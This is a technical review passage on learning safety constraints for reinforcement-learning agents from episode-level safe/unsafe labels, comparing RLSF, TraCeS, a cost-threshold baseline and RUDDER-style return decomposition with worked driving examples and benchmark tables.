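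This difference cannot be negative, so a policy that stays within the threshold under the estimated cost also stays within it under the true cost. This guarantee is the main attraction of RLSF, because it holds even though the designer can't see the true cost.

This method can cause extreme and unnecessary caution. If steps were independent, the score of an allowed step would be roughly the share of segments that the labeler marked safe, so the cut-off would start to flag allowed steps once about half the segments were unsafe. For a drive of 400 steps, that happens when more than about one step in 576 is forbidden. Beyond that point, nearly every step has an estimated cost of 1, and the guarantee holds only because almost no policy can satisfy the constraint.

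More training doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. A policy that treats F as costly will avoid following other cars closely, so it won't produce the C F C drives that would show that F is safe. Chirra and colleagues suspect a feedback loop of this kind in one of their experiments, where the policy became too cautious when they kept only about the last two rounds of feedback. They suggest that the policy also forgot earlier labels. They note that the loop sustains only overestimates of cost, because when the estimate for a region is too low, the policy goes there and collects the labels that correct it.

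### What the guarantee depends on

The proof requires correct labels, but RLSF can still work with some mistakes because of the cut-off. If the labeler occasionally misses a violation, X's score equals the share of its segments labeled safe, and RLSF still flags X as long as that share is below one half. Random mistakes are therefore less dangerous than systematic ones. If a reviewer usually overlooks one kind of violation, such as tailgating at night, the network will learn to score it as safe.

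The labeled data must include every step that the policy might take. If no recorded drive used the hard shoulder, both counts are zero, the formula for *p* is undefined, and the network outputs a number based on whatever the hard shoulder resembles in the data. A policy trained to maximize reward is quite likely to try it. RLSF reduces this risk by requesting labels on episodes that contain unfamiliar states, but a new action in a familiar state doesn't trigger a request.

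Allowed steps also need good coverage for the policy to be useful. In their slides, Chirra and colleagues assume that each safe state is labelled "safe" at least once, and they note that only segments of length one guarantee this. With the exact product, one such label would be enough to show that a state is safe. RLSF's cut-off requires more, as F received ten safe labels and still fell below one half.

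The guarantee also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, but a network tends to give similar inputs similar scores. In the *Circle* tasks described below, a robot violates the rule when it is 0.7 or more from the center line. Positions at 0.69 and 0.71 are nearly identical inputs, so the score may cross one half slightly beyond 0.7, and some violations will then receive no penalty.

Finally, the labels must follow the any-unsafe-step rule. Suppose instead that an episode is unsafe only if it contains more than 25 speeding steps, and that the data include 900 safe episodes with 10 speeding steps each and 100 unsafe episodes with 60 each. Speeding then occurs 9,000 times in safe episodes and 6,000 times in unsafe ones, so its score is 9,000/15,000 = 0.6 and its estimated cost is 0. A policy that speeds all the time therefore appears perfectly safe. This error is dangerous because it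 underestimates cost, and more data of the same kind would not correct it.

### Results on simulated robots and cars

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated tasks, with six training runs per task. A script produced the labels from the simulator's true costs. For comparison, they trained policies directly on those costs with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that raises or lowers the penalty on cost until the policy meets the threshold. RLSF trains its policies with the same algorithm, so the comparison largely isolates the effect of estimating the costs. The comparison is also strict, because it sets the average RLSF run against the best PPO-Lagrangian run. On 7 of the 11 tasks, RLSF earned at least about 80% of that best run's reward.

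Seven of the tasks had whole-episode labels and a threshold of zero:

| Task | Steps per episode | Episodes labeled | Reward, as share of best PPO-Lagrangian run | Steps in violation, RLSF | Steps in violation, best PPO-Lagrangian run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 80% | 1.90% | 0.40% |
| Car Circle | 500 | 1,063 | 65% | 0.54% | 0.84% |
| Biased Pendulum | 1,000 | 3,939 | 101% | 0% | 0% |
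| Blocked Swimmer | 1,000 | 647 | 71% | 0.01% | 3.91% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 4,113 | 76% | 0.06% | 0.42% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,925 | 83% | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4,170 | 94% | 0.05% | 0.16% |

These results are good evidence that label copying can produce useful costs from one label per 500 or 1,000 steps. Violations occurred on fewer than 1% of steps on every task except Point Circle. Two methods that imitate approved episodes and avoid rejected ones did much worse overall, even though they had a label for every episode. One of them broke the rule on 93% of steps in Blocked Swimmer.

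However, the rules in these seven tasks were simple. Each set a limit on position or speed, such as half the top speed of a robot trained without constraints. A classifier only has to learn that limit, and a robot that stays well inside it will get many safe labels. None of the tasks used a rule that combines several conditions, as a rule about overtaking would.

The other four benchmark tasks, Point Goal, Car Goal, Point Push and Car Push, have obstacles that the robot touches only briefly. RLSF used segments of length one there, so the script labeled every step. These tasks therefore do not test credit assignment, though they do show that a network can learn a cost from labeled steps and that a policy can train on that cost. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments on Point Goal, the estimated costs rose far above the true ones and performance dropped significantly. The two Goal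 tasks are among RLSF's seven successes. The other five successes are on the seven tasks with whole-episode labels, if HalfCheetah's 76% counts as "about 80%".

The driving experiments also used one label per step, because untrained policies drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe. RLSF learned to handle a blocked road, a lane change and overtaking against oncoming traffic, under a cost that depended on speed, position and distance to other vehicles. Its violation rate was comparable to that of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost and much lower than that of a policy trained on reward alone. A script can label every step, but this is hardly practical for a person, since the 7,892 labeled episodes of 1,000 steps in Point Goal come to nearly 7.9 million labels.

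If the network has learned what the rule forbids, its costs should also be useful for a different robot. Chirra and colleagues learned costs with the simple Point robot, then used them to train the four-legged Doggo without any new labels. They had left the robot's own speed and acceleration readings out of the cost network's input, so it used only sensor readings about the task. On Circle, where the labels covered whole episodes, Doggo earned 74% of the reward it earned with the true cost and broke the rule on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% with the true cost. On Goal, where each step had its own label, it earned 83% of the reward, and its average cost was 37.3, compared with 40.9 with the true cost and a threshold of 40. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

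Chirra and colleagues also tried to reduce the excess caution by raising the threshold by a fixed amount δ. On Car Circle, where RLSF had its lowest relative reward among the tasks with whole-episode labels, larger values of δ gave better results. The guarantee holds only if δ is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody can measure without the true cost. The overestimate also changes with the policy. It is 0.40 for the hundred drives, but raising the threshold from 0 to 0.40 could allow a new policy that breaks the rule in 40% of its drives. F and X have the same estimated cost, so the new policy could reach the threshold through cutting in alone, which would leave no overestimate to offset the higher threshold.

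### When a supervisor stops the episode

A supervisor who can stop a robot will often do so before anything forbidden happens. A classifier that treats each stop as a violation at that moment would then learn to forbid the approach to a hazard, in addition to the hazard itself. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this a year before RLSF by modeling the supervisor's foresight:

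$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

The sum covers the steps the supervisor expects from the current state *s* onwards. The constants α and γ describe how cautious the supervisor is. With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, a single step of cost 1 leads to a stop with probability 0.63 if it is happening now, 0.28 if it is five steps away and 0.10 if it is ten steps away. With γ = 0.98, the probability for a step ten steps away rises to 0.56. When the future is certain, the probability of no stop is again a product with one factor per step, as in RLSF's likelihood, except that these steps come after the label and more distant ones count for less.

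Poletti and colleagues estimated the costs as a weighted sum of features and used Bayesian inference to find the weights. In a simulation with one goal and five fixed hazards, their agent learned from 100 rounds of feedback and earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. But the simulated supervisor followed the formula above, so the experiment doesn't test supervisors who behave differently.

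Poletti and colleagues partly checked this with a survey, asking 100 volunteers to watch nine recordings and say whether and when they would stop the agent. For three of the four recordings in the published comparison, the median human stopping time was close to the model's time for at least one of several values of γ. This supports the idea that people look ahead, but a learner would still need to know which γ to use for a particular supervisor.

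More recent work keeps the stop signal but drops the model of the supervisor. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 recorded episodes per task, from highway driving and from a robot arm near a forbidden region. A program ended each episode at its first violation. The paper compared three ways of assigning costs to steps, using the same policy-learning algorithm for each. The first put a cost of 1 on the step where the violation occurred. The second, called Hazard, summed the outputs of two per-step classifiers, one predicting whether the step appears in any unsafe episode and the other whether it is the stopping point. The third, the paper's own method, spread the cost over the episode according to changes in a forecast of the outcome.

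The forecast-based costs led to substantially fewer violations than either alternative, even though the first source of cost marked the exact location of each violation. Gelo and colleagues attribute its worse performance to the scarcity of nonzero costs, which makes it hard to learn how dangerous earlier states are. On the highway, the costs predicted from Hazard fell quickly with distance from the final danger, whereas those from the forecast rose gradually as the car approached traffic. When the data are fixed, per-step classification may therefore provide a poor training signal even if its labels are correct.

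### When a step's safety depends on earlier steps

RLSF's network scores each step using only the current state and action. If accelerating is forbidden only when the car carries a loose load, and the state doesn't record the load, the same input is safe in one episode and unsafe in another. More labels don't help, because no single score is correct for both episodes.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for rewards. It treats the problem as multiple-instance learning, where the only labels are each episode's total reward. Its baseline scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Its other models pass the steps through an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next.

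In their *Key* task, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, but the state contains only its position. The models had these average squared errors:

| Model | Error on episode totals | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each step without memory, then adds | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Has memory, predicts the total, then takes differences between steps | 0.360 | 0.010 |
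| Has memory, scores each step, then adds | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| As above, but also sees the current step directly | 0.391 | 0.001 |

Memory reduced the error on totals by a factor of 16 or more. But the model with the best totals had step scores almost as poor as those of the baseline without memory. Its step scores were the differences between its predictions, and Early and colleagues suggest these were poor estimates because the model never had to produce a step score during training. Anyone who wants to interpret the steps therefore has reason to prefer models that score steps explicitly, even if they are slightly less accurate on whole episodes.

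Across five tasks, agents trained with the model in the last row came closest in performance to agents given the true reward and the hidden information, and on two tasks they did better. They also received the model's memory as part of their state. Without that memory, a policy could learn that treasure is sometimes valuable, but it could not act on whether the agent holds the key. A safety policy would also need the model's memory to account for the loose load.

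Early and colleagues used numeric totals from a program as labels in these experiments and did not test safe-or-unsafe labels. Low and colleagues have since combined a memory of earlier steps with binary labels and the exact product.

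## Estimate at which step the episode became unsafe

If a rule depends on earlier steps, a method needs a memory of them to score the current one. TraCeS (Low et al., 2026) therefore carries a memory through the episode. After every step, it estimates the probability that the episode so far contains no violation. A step's credit depends on how far the step lowers that probability. A 2024 forerunner by two of the three TraCeS researchers already had the memory but gave the step scores a different meaning.

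### A safety model with a memory

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) studies non-Markovian safety rules, which depend on earlier steps that the current state doesn't record. One simulated robot had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit, but its state included only its current speed. A short burst of speed was acceptable after a slow stretch but not after a fast one. In another task, a car could spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safety zone, so a fourth step outside was a violation.

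The labels followed an extended form of the any-unsafe-step rule, in which an episode is safe if and only if every segment within it is safe. To learn such a rule, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network similar to an LSTM, reads the episode in order and, at each step, updates a short list of numbers *h* that summarizes the steps so far. A second network takes the state, the action and *h*, and calculates the log-probability that the step is safe. The sum of these values is the log-probability that the whole episode is safe, so one very negative value is enough to make the episode unsafe. This is equivalent to multiplying the step probabilities, the exact calculation that RLSF dropped, except that each probability also depends on the history.

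For each task, Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 episodes from an agent learning without a safety constraint. A script labeled the episodes and many segments within them, and the trained model classified about 97% to 99% correctly. Low and Kumar then trained policies, aiming to keep 90% of episodes safe. In the robot and vehicle tasks, these policies became safe while still earning good rewards.

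They also tested a policy trained on the same step scores but without *h* as an input. It did worse on two walking robots and on a car driving in circles, though it still performed decently on almost all tasks. Low and Kumar suggest that such a policy can learn which histories usually precede a given state. For instance, a robot that is moving fast now has probably been moving fast for a while. This helps the policy only as long as the association between state and history holds.

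TraCeS keeps the recurrent summary but changes most of the rest. The 2024 model assumes that the safety of each step is independent of the others given *h*, and Low and Kumar trained it only once, before policy training. TraCeS doesn't need the independence assumption and continues to learn from new labels as the policy improves. It estimates whether a violation has occurred yet, so it can also represent a budget that runs out.

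### The probability that nothing has gone wrong yet

Let *P*ₜ be the estimated probability that the prefix up to step *t* contains no violation. TraCeS gives each step a factor *q*ₜ, the ratio between this probability after the step and before it:

$$q_0 = P_0, \qquad q_t = \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}, \qquad P_{T-1} = q_0\, q_1 \cdots q_{T-1} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} q_t$$

*T* is the number of steps. The product equals the final probability because each numerator cancels the next denominator. Statisticians split survival probabilities in the same way. A machine's chance of lasting ten years is the product of its chances of lasting each year, given that it survived the previous years.

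If violations are permanent, *P*ₜ can only fall or stay level, so every factor lies between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 means the step added no sign of a violation, and a factor of 0.5 means it halved the probability that the episode is still safe. For policy training, TraCeS turns each factor into an estimated cost, −log *q*ₜ. The cost is 0 for a factor of 1, about 0.69 for 0.5 and about 3.9 for 0.02.

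The estimated probability of safety is a product of factors no greater than 1, so it cannot rise again when a violation ends. Suppose the car that drifts out of its lane and returns is labeled safe at step 20, unsafe at step 40 and safe at step 60. The best fit to these labels is a probability of 1 at step 20 and 0.5 at both later steps, which gives the drift an estimated cost of 0.69 and the recovery a cost of 0. In a summary for general readers, Low and colleagues describe the method as designed for irreversible violations, such as a crash, entry into a forbidden region or an exhausted budget.

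### How the network calculates the factors

At each step, the encoder reads the state and the action and updates its summary from *h*ₜ to *h*ₜ₊₁. The encoder is small, with two stacked GRU layers of four numbers each. A decoder then compares the two summaries to judge what the step has changed. It has two layers of 64 units and outputs two numbers, μₜ and σₜ, which determine the logarithm of the factor:

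$$\log q_t = -\exp(\mu_t + \sigma_t \varepsilon_t), \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here εₜ is random noise from a standard normal distribution, so log *q*ₜ follows a negative log-normal distribution. An exponential is always positive, so log *q*ₜ is always negative and the factor *q*ₜ stays between 0 and 1 whatever the decoder outputs. The network therefore cannot represent a violation that later disappears. Without noise, μ = −4 gives a factor of 0.98 and μ = 1 gives 0.07. The spread σₜ measures the model's uncertainty about the step, and TraCeS uses it to choose which episodes to send to the labeler.

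A lower limit, or clamp, stops log *q*ₜ from falling below −7. This prevents the vanishing products and unstable gradients that long episodes can cause. At the limit, *q*ₜ is about 0.0009, so one such step still makes the episode almost certainly unsafe. Low and colleagues tried a looser limit of −10 on four tasks. Average costs stayed at or below the threshold, and rewards changed by −5% to +16%. Neither limit was better on every task.

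Training uses the binary cross-entropy loss, which was very unstable in Chirra and colleagues' tests. If *P* is the estimated probability that a prefix contains no violation, the loss is −log *P* when the labeler found none and −log(1 − *P*) otherwise. TraCeS calculates log *P* as a sum of clamped terms and usually fits it to many prefixes of each episode, the first only 5 or 20 steps long. Low and colleagues also started from a model they had trained on existing recordings, where it classified 89% to 97% of new labels correctly.

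The policy and the network that predicts its future costs both receive *h* along with the state. Without *h*, the policy would be penalized for using up a budget but have no information about how much was left. TraCeS took about 4% longer than the same policy algorithm with true costs on the two tasks that Low and colleagues timed. The larger practical burden, as Gelo and colleagues note, is that someone must be available to label new episodes during training.

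### One drive with a checkpoint label

In the 90 drives that remain after removing C F C, close following (F) always comes before a forbidden cut-in (X), so the final labels alone are consistent with any probability that F is safe. Suppose the labeler also gives each drive a checkpoint label after its second step. For C F X, the prefix C F is safe and the full drive is unsafe.

Two models could explain the final label equally well. One blames X and the other blames F:

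| | Model that blames X | Model that blames F |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for C | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Factor for F | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Factor for X | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Probability of no violation after C F | 0.970 | 0.020 |
| Probability of no violation after C F X | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Loss on the checkpoint label | 0.03 | 3.92 |
| Loss on the final label | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Unlike the final label, the checkpoint label can distinguish the models, because the model that attributes the unsafe label to F assigned a 2% probability of being safe to a prefix that the labeler found safe. Training therefore pushes the factor for F towards 1 and the factor for X towards 0. The estimated costs are then about 0.01 for C, 0.02 for F and 3.9 for X.

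F gets almost no credit because nothing forbidden has happened by then, and the labels on C F reflect that. F is still a warning sign. In the full set of 100 drives, 75% of those that began C F ended unsafe, so the predicted probability of an unsafe ending would rise sharply at F. TraCeS instead estimates where the violation happened, the first of the three meanings a step credit can have.

Checkpoints also limit how late a network with memory can register a violation. Suppose the violation in a drive C X C happens at the second step. With only a final label, the network could give X a factor of 1 and the last C a factor near 0, because *h* still records that X occurred. A network without memory couldn't do this, since it would have to give C a factor near 0 in safe drives too. If a checkpoint shows that the drive was already unsafe by step 40, the factors up to step 40 must account for the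 violation.

### What a low factor does and does not mean

A low factor marks the step at which the model receives new evidence of a violation, which can be later than the violation itself. Suppose a car brushes against a cyclist and none of its sensors registers the contact. Two seconds later the car swerves, and in the labeled data such swerves usually follow a collision. The estimated probability of no violation therefore falls at the swerve.

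A high factor is even weaker evidence. Once *P*ₜ has dropped to nearly zero, later factors hardly affect the predicted label, so the labels no longer determine them. If a car hits a second cyclist a minute after the first, the second collision may get a factor close to 1, so an engineer reviewing the drive can't take high factors after the first violation as a sign of safe driving.

An early version of the TraCeS paper from 2025 treated a factor of 1 as showing that the step had incurred no cost. The 2026 version explicitly makes no claim to recover the hidden costs. The problem is clearest with a budget, such as a rule that lets a robot exceed a speed limit for up to 25 steps. If a model knows this rule exactly, its probability of no violation stays at 1 through the first 25 speeding steps, so each of them has a factor of 1 and an estimated cost of 0. The 26th reduces the probability to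 zero and receives all the estimated cost, limited only by the clamp. Yet all 26 steps contributed equally, since the robot would have stayed within its budget if it had kept to the speed limit on any one of them.

A trained model is less certain about where the threshold lies, so it spreads the credit somewhat. Suppose its estimates fall as follows while the robot speeds:

| Speeding steps so far | Probability of no violation | Estimated cost of the last five speeding steps |
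|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.98 | – |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 2.30 |

The five steps across the threshold had 27 times the total cost of the five from 16 to 20. Low and colleagues found a similar pattern on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. Episodes with a total cost below 15 usually had a high estimated probability of being safe. That probability dropped rapidly as the total passed 25, and it varied most near 25. Within episodes, the estimated costs were concentrated around the point where the total crossed 25.

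This concentration does little harm to policy training and may even help. The policy takes *h* as input, so it can learn to slow down when the budget is almost used up and the cost rises. However, the estimated costs would mislead someone who wants to know why the robot exceeded its budget, because they assign most of the cost to the last few speeding steps and little to the first twenty. A fair explanation would divide the credit equally among all the steps that contributed.

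### A simpler model that learns costs and a threshold

No earlier method had learned safety constraints with both the costs and the threshold unknown, as far as Low and colleagues knew, so they built a simple one for comparison. Their *Cost-Threshold* baseline has a network without memory that gives each step a non-negative cost ĉ, and it learns a threshold *b̂* at the same time:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\hat b - \sum_t \hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

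The function σ turns the remaining budget into a probability. This probability is 0.5 when the total cost equals the threshold, and it approaches 1 when the cost is well below the threshold and 0 when the cost is well above it.

In theory, this baseline suits the benchmark tasks better than TraCeS does, because the tasks' labels also come from comparing a sum of per-step costs with a threshold. It would also give every speeding step an equal cost. However, it is hard to fit, because adding the same constant to the threshold and to every episode's total cost leaves all predictions unchanged. Low and colleagues think this ambiguity may explain the baseline's erratic results.

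### Results on twelve tasks

The tests covered four walking robots with a speed limit, four *Circle* tasks in which a simple robot or a car must stay within boundaries, and four *Run* tasks along an avenue. Every task had a threshold of 25. Low and colleagues trained eight policies per method on each task, with different random seeds, and tested each policy on 100 episodes. A script labeled prefixes every 20 steps, or every 5 in the *Run* tasks. A 1,000-step episode labeled every 20 steps had 50 labels, so the main results don't show how well one label per episode would work.

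PPO-Lagrangian was trained using the true costs and the true threshold, while RLSF was given only the threshold. For every method except PPO-Lagrangian, each table entry gives the average true cost per episode, followed by the reward as a share of PPO-Lagrangian's. RLSF has no results on the Run tasks because its published code doesn't support them.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, cost | RLSF | Cost-Threshold | TraCeS |
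|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 21.5 | 1.6 / 90% | 25.3 / 86% | 16.2 / 93% |
| Point Circle 2 | 29.1 | 2.6 / 96% | 22.7 / 96% | 19.8 / 99% |
| Car Circle 1 | 23.5 | 33.8 / 78% | 28.2 / 98% | 11.3 / 95% |
| Car Circle 2 | 28.3 | 20.2 / 85% | 44.0 / 94% | 11.9 / 94% |
| Ant | 14.4 | 5.8 / 67% | 20.3 / 93% | 19.5 / 87% |
| HalfCheetah | 2.1 | 0.5 / 82% | 99.7 / 87% | 22.4 / 79% |
| Hopper | 29.1 | 20.4 / 151% | 284.2 / 155% | 17.1 / 154% |
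| Walker2d | 10.3 | 0.3 / 104% | 16.7 / 93% | 24.1 / 82% |
| AntRun | 25.4 | – | 33.3 / 96% | 21.4 / 86% |
| BallRun | 17.8 | – | 35.3 / 84% | 24.7 / 79% |
| CarRun | 22.0 | – | 13.3 / 99% | 23.3 / 98% |
| DroneRun | 33.2 | – | 18.1 / 97% | 13.6 / 96% |

TraCeS is the only method whose average cost stayed below 25 on every task where it ran. Cost-Threshold's average cost stayed below 25 on five of the twelve tasks, even though it had more labeled episodes than TraCeS on ten of them. On Hopper, Cost-Threshold's policies broke the speed limit on an average of 284 steps. These results are strong evidence that TraCeS learns a usable constraint more reliably than a model that estimates costs and a threshold directly.

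On four of the five tasks where Cost-Threshold succeeded, it earned more reward than TraCeS, sometimes only slightly. The advantage of TraCeS is therefore that it fails less often. This matters a lot for safety because a designer who doesn't know the true costs can't easily tell which runs have failed.

PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the threshold of 25 on five tasks even though it used the true costs. It steers the average cost towards 25 and can easily end up slightly above it, so this result doesn't mean that learned costs are better than true ones. Three other algorithms that used the true costs also exceeded 25 on three to six of the twelve tasks, but a fourth, CPPO-PID, stayed below it on all four Run tasks. TraCeS has a different target, since it requires about 90% of episodes to be safe.

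The published averages don't show whether TraCeS met that target. On BallRun, an average cost of 24.7 could mean that nearly every episode stayed within the budget, or that half the episodes had a cost of 20 and the other half had an unsafe cost of 29.4. Averaging over eight training runs can also hide failed runs. On Walker2d, the runs had a mean cost of 24.1 and a standard deviation of 3.9, which is possible only if at least one run averaged more than 25.

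### Where TraCeS gives up reward

Safer behavior often earns less reward, but that doesn't explain TraCeS's lower reward on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,008 points and broke the speed limit 2.1 times on average. RLSF earned 2,469 points with 0.5 violations. TraCeS earned 2,373 points with 22.4 violations, so it had less reward and more violations than either of them.

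On Walker2d, TraCeS had the lowest reward and the highest cost of the four methods. Low and colleagues suggest, in discussing a related experiment, that good walking on this task often happens close to the speed limit. Small errors in the step credits near the limit would then change the policy a lot. This could explain the loss of reward, though the policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian and RLSF walked faster and violated the limit less. Either the estimated costs must be imprecise enough on this robot to steer the policy towards a poorer solution, or the repeated updates to those costs must disturb its training.

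The opposite happened on Hopper, where TraCeS earned 54% more reward than PPO-Lagrangian. This gap is due more to PPO-Lagrangian's poor performance than to TraCeS. PPO-Lagrangian's eight runs varied widely around a low average, and RLSF and Cost-Threshold also earned over 50% more than it did.

### Whether the comparison with RLSF is fair

TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks on which both were tested. On Ant, it earned 30% more. RLSF also exceeded the threshold on one task, Car Circle 1. At face value, these results favor TraCeS, the newer method, especially since RLSF had the advantage of being given the threshold.

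However, Low and colleagues gave RLSF labels that contradict its central assumption, which is that a segment is labeled unsafe whenever it contains a forbidden step. In their tests, a segment was labeled unsafe only once the total cost since the start of the episode had passed 25. Suppose a robot speeds for its first 30 steps and then walks slowly for the other 970. With a label every 20 steps, the first segment counts as safe even though the robot was speeding throughout. All later segments count as unsafe, even those in which it only walked slowly. If RLSF copied each segment's label to its steps, 20 of the 30 speeding steps would be labeled safe and all 970 slow steps would be labeled unsafe. From this episode alone, RLSF would classify speeding as allowed and slow walking as forbidden.

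Other episodes would correct part of this error, and RLSF did learn workable policies. But its average cost was below 6 on five of the eight tasks, well under the limit of 25. The policies would be this cautious if harmless steps were often labeled unsafe after the budget had run out. If each segment had been labeled according to its own steps, RLSF might have used more of the budget and earned more reward.

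The comparison is a fairly good guide to which method to choose when the labels come from a hidden budget, but it can't show which assigns credit better when each is used as intended. The two methods also gather data differently. The episodes labeled for RLSF were chosen in a separate test environment, while those for TraCeS were chosen from the episodes its policy produced in training.

The methods also used different numbers of labeled episodes, with 5,830 for TraCeS and 3,244 for RLSF on Point Circle 1. When Low and colleagues limited TraCeS to slightly fewer labeled episodes than RLSF, its reward on that task fell from 43.2 to 40.6, just under RLSF's 41.9. On Point Circle 2, both methods earned 39.9. RLSF's average cost was much lower on both tasks, at 1.6 and 2.6 compared with 15.5 and 22.2 for TraCeS. With similar numbers of labels, RLSF therefore did at least as well on these two tasks,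 even though the labels didn't suit it.

### A small test with a human labeler

In one experiment, a person labeled the episodes. The HalfCheetah robot had to keep its balance for 150 steps, and the labeler watched each recording and marked it unsafe if the robot fell. Low and colleagues switched off the normal reward, so the policy learned only from the safety labels. They trained each method three times, with 100 labeled episodes per run. The labeler then judged 10 new episodes from each run without knowing which method had produced them.

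| Method | Episodes without a fall | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 20 of 30 | 66.7% |
| RLSF | 15 of 30 | 50.0% |
| Cost-Threshold | 10 of 30 | 33.3% |

This comparison is fairer to RLSF, because a fall is a single visible event and the labels fit the any-unsafe-step rule. TraCeS and RLSF differ by only five episodes. Even if all 30 episodes were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 49% to 81% for TraCeS and about 33% to 67% for RLSF.

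Each group of 10 episodes comes from one trained policy, so the episodes are not independent. Only one set of per-run results fits the reported means and standard deviations: TraCeS succeeded in 5, 6 and 9 episodes out of 10, RLSF in 4, 5 and 6, and Cost-Threshold in 1, 2 and 7. The best Cost-Threshold run therefore beat two of the three TraCeS runs. With three runs per method, if two methods were equally good, every run of the method predicted to win would still beat every run of the other by chance one time in 20.

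The study shows that TraCeS can learn something useful from 100 human judgments and that the whole procedure works without a script. It is still unclear whether TraCeS learns more than RLSF from the same judgments. A fall is among the easiest violations to recognize, so the result is little evidence of how TraCeS would handle labels for a jerky drive or a risky overtake, on which two reviewers might disagree.

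## Spread the label by changes in predicted risk

TraCeS gives close following (F) almost no credit, but *return decomposition* relies on a different forecast. After every step, a sequence model predicts how the whole episode will end, and the step's credit is the change in that prediction. If an unsafe episode counts as 1 and a safe one as 0, and Ĉₜ is the prediction after step *t*, the credit is

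$$\tilde c_t = \hat C_t - \hat C_{t-1}$$

This kind of credit means that risk became predictable at this step, which is the second of the three meanings. F can therefore get a large credit even though the rule allows F.

### The hundred drives, scored by forecast

For the full set of 100 drives, the forecasts were 0.40 after the first step, 0.75 after C F and 0.17 after C C. The third step settles the outcome. If the forecast before the drive is 0, the differences are:

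| Episode | Number | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C F X | 30 | +0.40 | +0.35 | +0.25 | 1 |
| C C X | 10 | +0.40 | −0.23 | +0.83 | 1 |
| C F C | 10 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.75 | 0 |
| C C C | 50 | +0.40 | −0.23 | −0.17 | 0 |

The 0.40 on the first step is the share of unsafe drives in the data. Every drive begins with C, so this credit carries no information about cruising. Starting from a forecast of 0.40 would remove it, but each drive's credits would then add up to its label minus 0.40, and the threshold would have to be lowered by 0.40 too.

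A step gets negative credit when it made an unsafe ending less likely. In C F C, the final C gets −0.75, which cancels all the credit the drive had accumulated. TraCeS has no equivalent because its estimated costs are never negative.

F gets +0.35 because 30 of the 40 cars that followed closely went on to cut in. In those drives, the cut-in itself (X) gets only +0.25, although it is the only violation, because an unsafe ending was already likely. After C C, the same violation gets +0.83. The credit for X therefore measures how unexpected the violation was, and an engineer who looked for the highest credit in a C F X drive would pick the first step.

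Like copied labels, these credits depend on the policy that produced the drives. With another 80 drives of the form C F C, 40 of the 180 drives would be unsafe, including 30 of the 120 that began C F. The forecast would then rise only from 0.22 to 0.25 at F, reducing F's credit to 0.03.

### RUDDER and the search for early signs

The idea comes from research on delayed rewards. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) tried to give each step a reward equal to the full change it made in the expected outcome. The rewards for later steps then average zero, so a learner can value an action by averaging the rewards that immediately follow it. The hundred drives have this property. After C F, the third step gets +0.25 in 30 drives and −0.75 in 10, which averages to zero.

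RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict the episode's total reward at every time step, then uses the change in prediction from one step to the next as the reward for that step. It adds any error in the last prediction as an extra reward at the end, so the total stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving reward within an episode this way leaves the best policy unchanged.

Late states often reveal the outcome. If the last camera image shows a dented bumper, a network can predict the label from that image without using the lane change that led to the dent. RUDDER therefore feeds the network the differences between consecutive steps, so that later inputs don't simply repeat what earlier ones contained.

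The LSTM's memory also makes the credits less noisy. A network without memory estimates the outcome afresh from each state, and its errors show up as credits. If each forecast is off by about 0.05, independently of the others, a typical uneventful step gets a credit of about 0.07, positive or negative. An LSTM carries over most of its information from the previous step, so consecutive errors tend to be similar and largely cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the next. Arjona-Medina and colleagues still list spurious rewards and trouble with very long sequences among RUDDER's limitations.

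In three small artificial tasks, RUDDER learned significantly faster than every other method tested. In one task, an agent could run from a bomb for small immediate rewards or first try to defuse it for a large reward at the end. RUDDER's advantage over Q-learning grew exponentially with the delay before the reward.

The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. RUDDER had the higher average score during training on 32 games, and the PPO baseline did on 20. For final scores, the split was 29 to 23, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. RUDDER improved scores considerably on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards, such as *Bowling*. This suggests that the method helps where delay is the main obstacle, as it usually is with a safety label at the end of an episode.

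### The link to a risk critic

A *risk critic* is a value function for the probability of a future violation. If an episode's cost is 1 when it ends unsafe and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted cost from a given point onwards is that probability. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the ideal credit is the difference between consecutive action values. For safety labels, this credit is therefore the change in the risk critic's output from one timestep to the next.

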